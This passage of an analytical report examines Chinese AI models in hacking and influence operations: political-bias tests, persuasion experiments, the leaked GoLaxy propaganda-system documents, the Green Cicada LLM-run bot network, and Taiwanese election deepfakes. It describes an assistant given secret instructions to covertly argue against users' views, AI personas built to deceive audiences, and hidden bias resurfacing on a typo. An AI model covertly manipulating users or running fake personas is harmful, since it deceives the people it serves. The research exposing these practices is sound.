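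Exposed files avoid that bias because investigators find them whichever model the hackers used. The files show that hackers used mainly DeepSeek in Zhuhai, both Claude and DeepSeek in the Hunt.io case, and ChatGPT at the hacking start-up, where employees used it to help build a tool for decrypting stolen Signal messages. Three cases are too few to establish which models are most popular, but they suggest that some hackers choose a model for each task, much as other programmers do, and have little loyalty to Chinese ones.

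### The autumn warnings

On 24 November 2026, the UK's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

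The two routes that the NCSC described call for different responses, because providers can cut off resold access but not privately run open models. To cut off resold access, a provider must first spot the account, and the reseller may soon supply another. Many of the open models that attackers run are probably Chinese, since Chinese developers make most of the widely used ones, but the rise in attacks does not show how much any one model contributed. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in September, when the rise began, but the timing alone does not show that attackers switched to it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too late to have started the rise.

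Like TeamT5's count, an increase in reported attacks can partly reflect greater attention. By November, many defenders were looking for signs of AI, and some would have attributed fast, repetitive attacks to AI when ordinary scripts could have produced them. But the NCSC's warning does not depend on AI companies disclosing misuse, so it provides some of the information that is missing when developers publish nothing.

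The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. In Zhuhai, ordinary access settings had stopped the DeepSeek agent even on systems running outdated software.

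## Tests of political content and persuasion

Chinese AI models could spread propaganda in two ways. A model might repeat Beijing's official positions to ordinary users who ask about Taiwan or Xinjiang, or someone might direct it to write covert propaganda for other people to read. Researchers have tested the first possibility many times and the second much less. Results for one are weak evidence about the other, because a model that recites slogans may not persuade anyone, and a model with no political slant could still write good propaganda for any client.

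### CAISI's political questions

For its September 2025 report on DeepSeek, CAISI asked models 190 open-ended questions in English and Chinese about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI then checked the answers for misleading Communist Party talking points. It reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these talking points as the American models did. TechRepublic gives rates for DeepSeek V3.1 of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. The bias also appeared when the models ran locally, so filters on DeepSeek's website can't explain it.

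In November 2025, CAISI used a larger set of questions and added Spanish and Arabic. The answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in the other two languages. Because the questions changed, Kimi's 26% can't be compared with V3.1's 12%. R1-0528, the May 2025 update of DeepSeek's R1, scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese. CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, a group that included the original R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B.

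These percentages measure agreement with talking points, so a model that avoids most sensitive questions can score low. IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), a summary of an East Asia Forum article, reports that R1 refused or deflected roughly 85% of prompts on politically sensitive topics.

CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no political test, so the newer results come from other sources. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, put hundreds of questions to current models and scored the answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). DeepSeek's old R1 leaned furthest towards Beijing, followed by Qwen3.8-Max, Tencent's Hy4 Preview and Kimi K3. But the Chinese and American models' scores overlapped, and one Chinese model, MiMo V2.6 Pro, leaned less towards Beijing than Google's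 Gemini 4 Argon. GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and listed the evidence.

Most of the recent Chinese models Ozerov tested rarely refused to answer and more often endorsed the official position, though DeepSeek's latest model still refused many questions. When Ozerov forced the models to answer yes or no, the results sometimes changed substantially, and the models reasoned more about which answer was expected. Multiple-choice tests may therefore poorly reflect what users see.

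The German company Aleph Alpha published a harsher result in September 2026. Across 967 sensitive topics, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers 17–41% of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Otherwise, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer.

### The Swedish-funded study

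*Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues, looked for subtler bias. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded the study, which they wrote for the China Media Project, the group that examined the monitoring dataset on Baidu's server. They tested models from ten companies, including foreign firms that had built on Chinese models. They ran most of the models outside the developers' own websites, opened a new chat for each question, and asked it three times if they doubted the first answer. The study is qualitative, so it describes the kinds of bias that occur but not how common they are.

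Official guidance affected all ten companies' models. Colville and colleagues distinguish "hard propaganda", short answers full of official slogans, from "soft propaganda", which looks like an ordinary answer but includes only selected facts. When they asked DeepSeek how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, it gave no figure and described the government's swift response. A user who didn't know about the scandal would have little reason to distrust that answer.

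Some of the bias survived when other companies adapted the models. The Japanese company Abeja built a model on Qwen2.5. When asked about Xinjiang, the model responded that Alibaba Cloud had developed it and that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot built on DeepSeek V3, gave balanced information when testers asked about the history of Taiwan as "its own country". When they mistyped "its" as "it's", NurAI replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times, so the extra training had apparently hidden the old behaviour without removing it.

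The evidence from Qwen3's hidden reasoning is weaker than it looks, because the testers wrote the beginning of that reasoning themselves to get the model to reveal the rest. They wrote that the model needed to remember what its fine-tuning had taught it to say about China, and ended with the number 1, as if starting a list. Qwen3 continued with rules such as staying positive and avoiding criticism. But a language model continues whatever text it receives, and this text already implied that such rules existed. The list may reflect Qwen3's training or may only be a plausible continuation. Trying the same opening with another country's name would help distinguish the two.

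### Where the bias comes from

Bias can enter a model during its initial training if censors have shaped the text it learns from. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in Nature in which researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 13B further on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. American companies' models show a similar effect. In the same study, Claude Opus's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English answers in 88.2% of comparisons. Anthropic need not have intended this, because much of the Chinese text available for training comes from a censored internet.

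Chinese developers add to the bias in later training because they have to satisfy the regulator's content rules, including the refusal test for registered services. DeepSeek's models suggest that later training matters more than the original data. Colville and colleagues found almost no guidance in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and some of the highest levels in R1-0528. DeepSeek built R1-Zero and R1 from the same base model but did not train R1-Zero on written sample answers.

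The language of the question changes the result, usually in the direction CAISI found. Ozerov reports that most models are more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, and that the difference is much larger for Chinese models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty and found that the same model could give substantively different answers in the two languages. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, so he has a stake in the subject.

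One explanation is that a model infers from the language what kind of answer its user expects. In Ozerov's tests, telling the models that a U.S. company was using them generally reduced their pro-China lean. But the pattern has exceptions. When the China Media Project asked Qwen whether negative foreign opinion of China was a security risk, the English answer followed the official line more closely than the Chinese and Danish ones, according to Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem*. On hosted services, an account's location may also make little difference. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, one of the few tests to include Baidu's Ernie, used accounts set to New York and asked questions in Chinese. Ernie, Qwen and DeepSeek all kept strictly to Beijing's narratives.

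How a model is hosted can make its answers more or less balanced. Colville and colleagues compared Kimi K2 Thinking's published weights with Moonshot's international chatbot, which could search the web. The weights alone produced the official Chinese line on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy, while the chatbot gave balanced answers on both, using sources such as Human Rights Watch. But on some other questions, including ones about Xinjiang, the chatbot began an answer from foreign sources and then replaced it with a refusal, apparently because of a filter.

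Training a new model on a Chinese model's outputs seems not to pass on the bias. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that CTGT, a San Francisco AI lab, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model answered that the evidence showed they existed. CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts but tested only one combination of old and new model. Its result doesn't contradict the findings on Abeja and NurAI, because those companies modified the Chinese models directly instead of training new models on their outputs.

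### Experiments on persuasion

To measure persuasion, researchers randomly assign some people to talk with a persuasive model and compare their views afterwards with those of a control group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Nine of the 13 models in the first experiment were versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

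Across the experiments, models told to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Among models that the researchers had tuned in the same way, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.8 points. The largest Qwen model in this group used 180 times as much computation as the smallest, so on this trend it would be about four points more persuasive.

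Training a model to persuade can matter more than its size. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most. Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about six points to nine, which matched a much larger version of GPT-4o. They did not test the method on Qwen, but it is not specific to Llama, so a propagandist could probably make a small downloaded model highly persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, but this would deter propagandists less than legitimate users.

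A month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The researchers' follow-up result covers only GPT-4o, so it doesn't establish how long Qwen's influence lasts.

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few people do in daily life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 American voters an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For some participants, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an unmodified assistant for eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views differ.

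| What participants experienced | People compared | Change in views |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 2,566 | 0.034 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 1,406 | 0.36 |
| A paid task to discuss social media with a biased assistant | 2,922 | 0.168, and 0.101 three weeks later |

On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, the open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points, while the covert arguments moved it by one. Participants rarely gave the assistant a chance to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the people in the covert group never had basic income come up in a conversation.

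Lack of exposure is only part of the explanation. If the covert effect came entirely from the 60% who had such a conversation, it would average about 0.057 among them, still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a full argument. Participants used a mix of the two models, so the overall result doesn't show how persuasive DeepSeek is by itself.

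No published experiment appears to compare the persuasiveness of current Chinese flagship models with that of American ones. *DeliberationBench* (2026) included DeepSeek V3.1 among six models, but it tested whether talking to AI changes views in the same way as organised public deliberation. The second experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had 6,157 participants and used only American models. Even among those, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved views on the minimum wage about 1.6 times as far as Grok 4 did, so results for one company's model are a poor guide to another's.

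### Would a model refuse to write propaganda?

No public test appears to measure how often Chinese models refuse requests for covert propaganda, either. The closest test is by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Osmonbekov reports that the board asked ten models, including at least one from DeepSeek, to write political criticism such as protest flyers. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about governments that restrict speech and 14% of requests about less restrictive ones.

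The Oversight Board was looking for excessive caution about legitimate speech, which is almost the opposite of willingness to help with influence operations. A model that won't write a flyer against Xi Jinping might still write 500 posts in the names of invented Taiwanese voters. Velez and colleagues' experiment is more relevant. They chose DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 partly because both were good at finding openings for the hidden argument, which implies that neither reliably refused to make it.

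Training a model to refuse such work is difficult for the same reason as with exploits. A request for 20 short posts in favour of a candidate could come from her campaign staff or from a foreign intelligence service that plans to publish them under false names. The deception happens when somebody posts the text, and there may be no sign of it in the model's input.

### Why there is no cyber range for influence

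A program can check whether an agent on a cyber range has taken over the final machine, but a propaganda campaign succeeds only if people see the material and change what they think or do. Whether they do depends on the accounts used, the platform's moderators, the timing and other news, most of which the model doesn't control.

The number of people a model reaches can matter more than any difference in persuasiveness between models. Suppose a chatbot moves support by 21 percentage points among people who talk to it, as the open conversation did, but only one in 100 people in the target population does so. Support in the whole population then moves by about 0.2 points. A model half as persuasive that reached ten times as many people would have five times the effect.

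Researchers also haven't agreed on what to measure. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies that met its criteria. Their measures included changes in attitude, stated intentions, compliance with a request and people's ratings of how persuasive a message was, though someone may rate a message as persuasive without changing their vote.

A realistic test of persuasion would require running a deceptive campaign on people who had not agreed to take part, which an ethics board would be unlikely to allow. It would also need a similar group that never saw the campaign, for comparison. Evaluators can safely measure some parts of a campaign, such as the cost of each post or whether readers recognise it as machine-written, but good results on these would not show that anyone had changed their mind.

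### Influence operation or exported censorship?

Some official and policy writing treats built-in bias as a form of attack. The House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) says DeepSeek's model "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". Colville and colleagues call Chinese models a "Trojan horse" for propaganda abroad. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* warns that as the models spread globally, they can reproduce their information controls at scale.

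The best evidence for this view is bias on subjects outside China. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek hid key facts about Estonia's security and inserted Chinese propaganda, according to Sarah Cook, writing for the think tank CEPA. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* reports that when asked about the killings in Bucha, Ukraine, DeepSeek answered vaguely and added that China had always supported peace. But Chinese media give readers in China the same account of the war, so a model trained for the domestic market could repeat it even if nobody planned to mislead Estonians.

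Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, uses a definition that requires a coordinated campaign, false or consciously distorted information, and a political intention to cause harm. Built-in bias often involves distorted information, but the tests don't establish a campaign aimed at foreigners or an intention to harm them. Kimi K2 Thinking repeated far more talking points in Chinese than in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An operation aimed at foreign readers would more likely do the reverse.

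Domestic censorship carried abroad therefore better explains most of the bias, though the bias could still serve the state. Colville and colleagues quote Chinese officials and scholars who hope AI will give China more influence over what the world reads. The government could also press developers to change how their next models answer in English. Outsiders would probably notice such a change only if they kept repeating the same tests.

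The effect on users is also unknown. The small effect of covert arguments about basic income suggests that occasional slanted remarks change few minds. But someone who asks a model about Xinjiang gets a whole answer on the subject and may accept it as fact, which none of these experiments tested.

Investigators can expose the people behind fake personas like those used before Taiwan's 2026 elections, and platforms can remove the accounts. Neither step helps when an app runs on a model with political bias in its weights and users don't know which model it is. Colville and colleagues recommend that EU law require companies to disclose the underlying model.

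## The GoLaxy documents and the Green Cicada network

Two cases come closer than tests of political bias to showing whether anyone has organised a covert campaign with a Chinese AI model. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee disclosed 399 pages from GoLaxy, a Beijing data company that had offered Chinese state bodies a system for covert propaganda. A year earlier, the Australian security firm CyberCX described at least 5,000 fake accounts on X and linked them to a researcher at Zhipu, the developer now called Z.ai. The GoLaxy papers contain a lot about clients and intentions but little about actual posts. CyberCX identified the accounts but could not prove who ran them.

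### How the documents surfaced

In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former US government technologist at Vanderbilt, a link to files in Mandarin. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that he took them for spam at first, then pasted passages into a language model to find out what they were. He brought in Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist who was "very skeptical" at first. According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), the leaker appears to have been an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions.

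Benson and Goldstein announced their findings in a guest essay in the New York Times, whose reporters also reviewed the files. In *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, published that August, Axios said it could not independently verify the documents. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) did not put the documents online until 8 September.

Evidence from outside the files suggests they are genuine. Former US officials told the Times that American spy agencies had information confirming that GoLaxy worked for China's Ministry of State Security and internal security agencies. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) lists customers from procurement records, including the Communist Party's internet offices in Tibet and Qinghai and a buyer named only as "A Unit", a label that military and intelligence bodies often use to hide their identity. After the Times asked GoLaxy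 for comment, Goldstein saw a section on government relationships disappear from the company's website.

GoLaxy called the Times' information "misinformation" and said it had built no bot network, had done no work related to Hong Kong or elections, used mainly open-source data and was a "purely independent commercial enterprise". Its claim of independence is the weakest, because its chairman is also deputy director of the state-run Institute of Computing Technology. Its denial of work on Hong Kong contradicts its sales pitch. Its denial that it built a bot network is harder to refute, because outsiders have identified only a handful of its accounts.

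Genuine documents can still contain false claims, and many of these pages are plans or pitches to senior officials.

### The Smart Propaganda System, step by step

GoLaxy calls its product the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. In its pitch, the company says about 50 people worked on it.

GoLaxy says its system first collects material from 8 million sources, including news outlets, social networks and messaging services, covering Hong Kong, Taiwan, the United States and India. Each day it groups the material into political events and works out which side each outlet and person takes. The Times reports that the company collected 1.8 million articles a day from WeChat, along with 4 million posts from X and 10,000 from Facebook.

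Next, the system builds profiles and selects targets. One example in the pitch involves Hong Kong's national security law and a planned visit to Taiwan by Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state. GoLaxy says it picked out more than 3,000 main participants, over 100 opinion leaders and more than 20 news outlets from 9.66 million Twitter users and 180,000 users in Hong Kong.

The Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab later analysed the files in detail, and The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises its findings. GoLaxy's Taiwan database held 170 detailed profiles of politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person on the island. The records came from closed databases, which appears to conflict with the company's emphasis on open sources. Another part of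 the database linked parties to their leaders and recorded each party's "attitude toward China". A user could search it for politicians who led campaigns against China in a particular town.

The third step is to create personas. One project aimed to make at least 100 that could imitate a target audience's opinions and way of speaking. The personas would communicate in Mandarin, English and Hoklo, a language widely spoken in Taiwan, and use text, photographs, audio and video in ten scripted scenarios. GoLaxy admits in the files that building convincing accounts without being detected is a bottleneck. To look like an ordinary person, each persona has to post from its own device and keep to one time zone, which makes a large network harder to run.

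To write the messages, the system looks for factual errors and faulty logic in opponents' statements, and for disagreements among the opponents. GoLaxy gives the example of using Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic response to answer Western critics. Software helps draft the text and then rewrites it in several styles for different audiences.

Operators then manage hundreds of accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms from one dashboard. The accounts can publish, comment and repost automatically. To see how people respond, the company can repeat the first step and track which subjects and opinions are gaining attention. One of its weekly reports, for 25 November to 1 December 2023, covered 634,448 items about Taiwan. This monitoring can detect a rise in discussion, but it can't show whether GoLaxy's posts caused the rise or changed anyone's mind.

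### Where DeepSeek comes in

Much of this system is older than the current generation of AI. The pitch describes Hong Kong's security law, passed in June 2020, as recent, so GoLaxy probably wrote the pitch more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Collecting posts, profiling people and controlling many accounts from a dashboard don't require a large language model. Software in 2020 could also rewrite text, but much less convincingly than today's models.

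Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The Times' evidence that GoLaxy used DeepSeek comes from GoLaxy's website, where the company said its public-facing platform had begun using the model. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study for the German Marshall Fund, also reports GoLaxy's claim that DeepSeek's products had made its monitoring of public opinion more effective.

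Axios and The Record go further and connect DeepSeek to the personas. Axios writes that GoLaxy created them with tools including DeepSeek's reasoning model, and allegedly deployed them before Taiwan's January 2024 election and against opposition to the Hong Kong law. But DeepSeek didn't release R1, its open reasoning model, until January 2025, so R1 can't have written posts for either campaign. GoLaxy may have added it to a persona system later.

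### Clients, partners and American names

A project overview on page 379 lists GoLaxy's active clients. They include the Taiwan Affairs Office, the Cyberspace Administration of China (which regulates the internet) and the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission (which commands the armed forces). Another is PLA Unit 61716, also called the 311 Base, which oversees psychological operations against Taiwan. Supplying that unit would be stronger evidence of use in influence operations than a procurement notice for a general office assistant, but the overview doesn't show what the unit bought.

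The pitch lists further users, including the Ministry of State Security, the Hong Kong and Macao Affairs Office, a military intelligence bureau and front-line military units. GoLaxy claims that they had deployed "some" of GoPro's technology, which would be true even of a ministry that used only the news monitoring. In a later paper, *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) write only that the company "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and the military.

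GoLaxy's partners include subsidiaries of Baidu and of the speech technology company iFlytek, as well as Meiya Pico, a state-controlled cybersecurity firm. Zhongke Ruijian is listed as a partner for creating virtual personas. The listing of Baidu's subsidiaries is not evidence that they supplied Ernie or knew about any propaganda.

The files also cover many Americans. The Times counted profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, all Republicans, and reported that GoLaxy tracked more than 2,000 other public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. The Online Citizen describes a US elections dashboard with data on all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023, and on 5,000 journalists and about 20,000 companies. The two accounts may concern different files, but since the number 117 appears in both, one of them may have misread it.

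The documents do not show how detailed the American profiles were or what GoLaxy did with them. Lobbying firms also keep files on members of Congress, so the profiles alone do not establish that GoLaxy ran an influence operation. Former officials told the Times that the U.S. government had seen no evidence of one in the United States.

### What outsiders observed

The strength of the evidence varies a great deal from one activity to another.

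| Activity | In the company's files | Evidence from outside the files |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the Ministry of State Security | Claimed in the pitch | Former US officials say American intelligence confirmed it |
| Campaign over Hong Kong's security law, 2020 | Lists of targets and messages playing down dissent | Apparently no posts traced to GoLaxy |
| Support for China's Covid policy | Fake Facebook accounts spreading Musk's praise | Apparently no posts traced to GoLaxy |
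| Taiwan's 2024 election | Monitoring reports and suggested messages | Apparently no campaign traced to GoLaxy |
| Personas | A plan for at least 100 | Four accounts |
| Operation in the United States | Profiles and a dashboard | US officials saw none |

Doublethink Lab found the four accounts and was confident that GoLaxy ran them. Engineers whose names and photographs appear in the documents had followed or befriended two of the accounts, which is good evidence that the documents are linked to activity on real platforms. But Ohlberg writes that the accounts were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be part of any sophisticated campaign.

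Public descriptions of the case differ most on Hong Kong and Taiwan. Benson and Goldstein wrote in their essay that AI propaganda was already "operational". Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) stated more cautiously that GoLaxy had "apparently deployed" AI-driven campaigns in both places. The Times reported from GoLaxy's internal documents that the company had undertaken campaigns there, but couldn't tell whether the company had used GoPro to write and distribute propaganda automatically.

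For Taiwan, the files show only planning for an influence operation. In December 2023, GoLaxy recommended messages that would exploit disagreements among Taiwanese voters, and the Times notes that "the company or others" could have spread them. The recommendations would become evidence of an operation if somebody matched them to posts from fake accounts, with dates and wording that were unlikely to have come from ordinary supporters of the opposition.

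Evidence of any effect is weaker still. GoLaxy's campaign in support of China's zero-Covid policy evidently did not overcome public opposition, and China abandoned the policy. In Taiwan, the Democratic Progressive Party kept the presidency but was weakened, and former officials and experts disagree about whether China's efforts contributed. James Mulvenon, a specialist in Chinese information operations, considers GoLaxy "incredibly important" but questions whether it can do what it promises. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) quotes Max Lesser, an analyst at a Washington think tank, who thinks AI can help with influence operations but says it "remains unclear whether it increases their impact".

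### An industry built for use at home

Ohlberg's German Marshall Fund study compares GoLaxy with its competitors, using the leaked files, company websites, procurement records and Chinese media reports. It supports the view that a market for this work exists and that human operators still do much of it. It adds little direct evidence of what GoLaxy posted, because Ohlberg was also working mainly from documents.

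The industry grew out of domestic politics. A scandal that spreads online can end a Party official's career, and since 2016 a central directive has required government bodies at every level to respond quickly to such scandals. Police departments, courts, hospitals and universities therefore pay for software that alerts them to criticism. GoLaxy was selling a monitoring system by 2009 and used the 2008 contaminated milk scandal to advertise it. Many companies now sell similar products, and no single firm dominates.

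Some also sell tools for organising paid or volunteer commenters. One of these, Army Dog, lets an administrator assign tasks, distribute talking points and check who has posted. These systems are partly automated, but people still do much of the commenting. Ohlberg found that fully autonomous systems were mostly still being tested, which doesn't fit The Record's description of an AI persona army that was "already operational".

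Foreign platforms are harder to manipulate than Chinese ones. In China, a client can often have criticism deleted as well as drown it out. Abroad, it can only drown it out, and Facebook and X may remove its accounts. Ohlberg reads the documents as evidence that GoLaxy struggled to create Facebook personas and was short of money. Such admissions are usually more credible than boasts, although a company asking its superiors for funding has a reason to say it is short of money.

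Generative AI helps most with the shortage of staff who can write naturally in foreign languages. It may therefore matter more for China's operations abroad than for those at home, where millions of people can already write the comments. Ohlberg expects AI to ease some of the limits the industry has long faced abroad, and warns that even crude accounts can do harm by flooding a discussion or reporting a critic's posts in large numbers.

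### Green Cicada

CyberCX noticed a network of X accounts, which it named Green Cicada, because the software running them malfunctioned. In May 2024, a cluster of the accounts began posting the same AI-generated response, CyberCX (2024) explained in a press release. The company traced at least 5,000 accounts and concluded that a system built on a language model was almost certainly controlling them together.

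The system seemed to reword divisive posts by real people and publish the results as new posts and replies. It also amplified the originals. Most of the subjects were American, including voter identification and Kamala Harris, whom the accounts criticized but also supported. They also posted about nuclear energy in Australia and riots in Britain.

CyberCX's *Green Cicada Network* (2024) gives several reasons for associating the system with China. The system probably used a Chinese-language model and had "links" to an AI researcher affiliated with both Tsinghua University and Zhipu, and stirring up arguments in democracies fits China's past operations. The link to the researcher is the most specific of these reasons, but it does not show that either institution was involved, and CyberCX did not attribute the network to Zhipu as a company. It thought it possible that a single individual had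 developed the system and that it ran on high-end consumer hardware.

Some accounts in the network accidentally posted a statement that an AI language model "must follow the guidelines and principles set by the Chinese government". This reads more like a model's reply declining a request than part of the accounts' instructions. An article by the Australian news site Crikey, reposted on a discussion forum in February 2026, describes it as the latter. If it is a model's reply, it would support the finding that the network used a Chinese model, but it would not help identify who was using it.

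Green Cicada was one of the largest fake networks, by number of accounts, that had been publicly exposed. But most of the accounts were dormant, and CyberCX judged the network unlikely to have much political influence as it stood. Activity rose sharply in July 2024 and the operators were fixing errors, so the firm warned that they might be preparing for the US presidential election in November. Large-scale interference doesn't seem to have followed. Former US officials later told the Times that China had mostly stayed out of the presidential race.

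The evidence fits an experiment better than a finished operation. The network posted on both sides of arguments. Russian operators have done this deliberately to divide people, but a test program that rewords whatever is popular would produce the same mixture. CyberCX described the system as in a "development or experimental state". Its press release also called the network "a weapon", which fits what the system might become more than what it had done. The experiment was still deceptive, because it took place among real users who did not know about it.

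### A smaller successor

In a February 2026 Clemson University report, *A New Brood*, Murray, Linvill and Warren described another network of AI-assisted accounts, whose owners posed as Australians, Americans and Filipinos. They judged it very likely that the network came from China and used a language model.

Crikey reported 27 "Australian", 62 "American" and 41 "Filipino" accounts, 130 in all. The operators had stolen the Australian ones from real people, which is one way around the bottleneck GoLaxy described. These accounts averaged 650 followers, and some had between 3,000 and 68,000. They posted about local events and outdoor activities, with occasional praise for life in China. In November 2025, accounts from all three groups suddenly began posting about corruption accusations against the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, a frequent target of Chinese propaganda.

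The Clemson researchers linked the network to Green Cicada because the two had similar phrasing, post lengths, hashtags and structure. These similarities could come from the same operators or from different people using the same kind of model and instructions. The evidence of a Chinese origin is firmer. X's location feature gave direct signs of one for eight accounts, and an account posing as American illustrated a post about a farmers' market with a picture that carried the watermark of China's state broadcaster.

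The new accounts still attracted little engagement. But they look more like an influence operation than the original network did, because they had consistent identities and helped promote a political story that suited Beijing. As with Green Cicada, the researchers could not prove that the Chinese government ran them.

### Model makers, contractors and the state

Neither case contains evidence that a model developer took part in an influence operation. DeepSeek and Zhipu both publish model weights, so GoLaxy and whoever built Green Cicada could have used their models without either developer knowing. CyberCX's summary does not identify the model behind Green Cicada.

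GoLaxy is a contractor with ties to the Chinese state. It grew out of a laboratory at the Institute of Computing Technology, and Sugon, a state-controlled supercomputer company, is an investor. Officials told the Times that the government may not direct GoLaxy's daily work but that the Communist Party has ultimate control over the company. No comparable record of Green Cicada's owners or clients has come to light, so any state role in that network is speculative.

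Doublethink Lab argues that China's reliance on commercial firms creates openings for sanctions and further investigation. Contractors do leave procurement records, partner lists and unhappy employees, which a military unit working alone might not. Sanctions would probably achieve less than exposure, because the market Ohlberg describes is full of companies with similar products, and a client could replace a blacklisted supplier. Removing accounts would disrupt GoLaxy more, because the company admits that accounts are the hardest thing for it to make.

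## AI personas and deepfake videos before Taiwan's 2026 elections

The GoLaxy files contained many plans but very few posts. Before Taiwan's local elections of 28 November 2026, by contrast, journalists, researchers and the government collected large numbers of fake videos and suspicious accounts, some of which reached wide audiences, but they did not establish which AI models had produced the material. Voters were choosing mayors, county magistrates and other local officials. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which governs Taiwan nationally and rejects Beijing's claim to the island, was competing mainly with the Kuomintang (KMT), which favours closer ties with China.

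| | BBC Verify and The Reporter | Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab | National Security Bureau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | More than 500 fake videos | Inauthentic social media accounts | More than 2.5 million "disputed or false" items |
| Period | Mostly since May 2025 | October and November 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Reach | Tens of millions of views | No figure for the whole set | No figure |
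| Main targets | DPP politicians | The DPP | Energy, food and defence policy, and candidates |
| AI tool | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### The fake videos

BBC Verify (the BBC's fact-checking team) and The Reporter (an independent Taiwanese outlet) linked the videos to a network connected with China. Most of the videos carried the mark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name, according to *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026), a Taiwanese news site's summary of the investigation. More than half of the views came in the four months before the vote.

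Some of the videos spread rumours that viewers might believe, such as that President Lai Ching-te held a US green card and would abandon Taiwan in a war, which his office denied. They also revived a claim that his predecessor, Tsai Ing-wen, had faked her doctorate, years after the London School of Economics confirmed that the degree was genuine. Other clips showed Lai in a McDonald's uniform or Tsai dancing. Few people would mistake those for real footage, so the total of 500 includes ridicule as well as deception. The videos treated KMT candidates such as Ko Chih-en more kindly, and one invented scene showed her fighting the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, Puma Shen, in a classroom.

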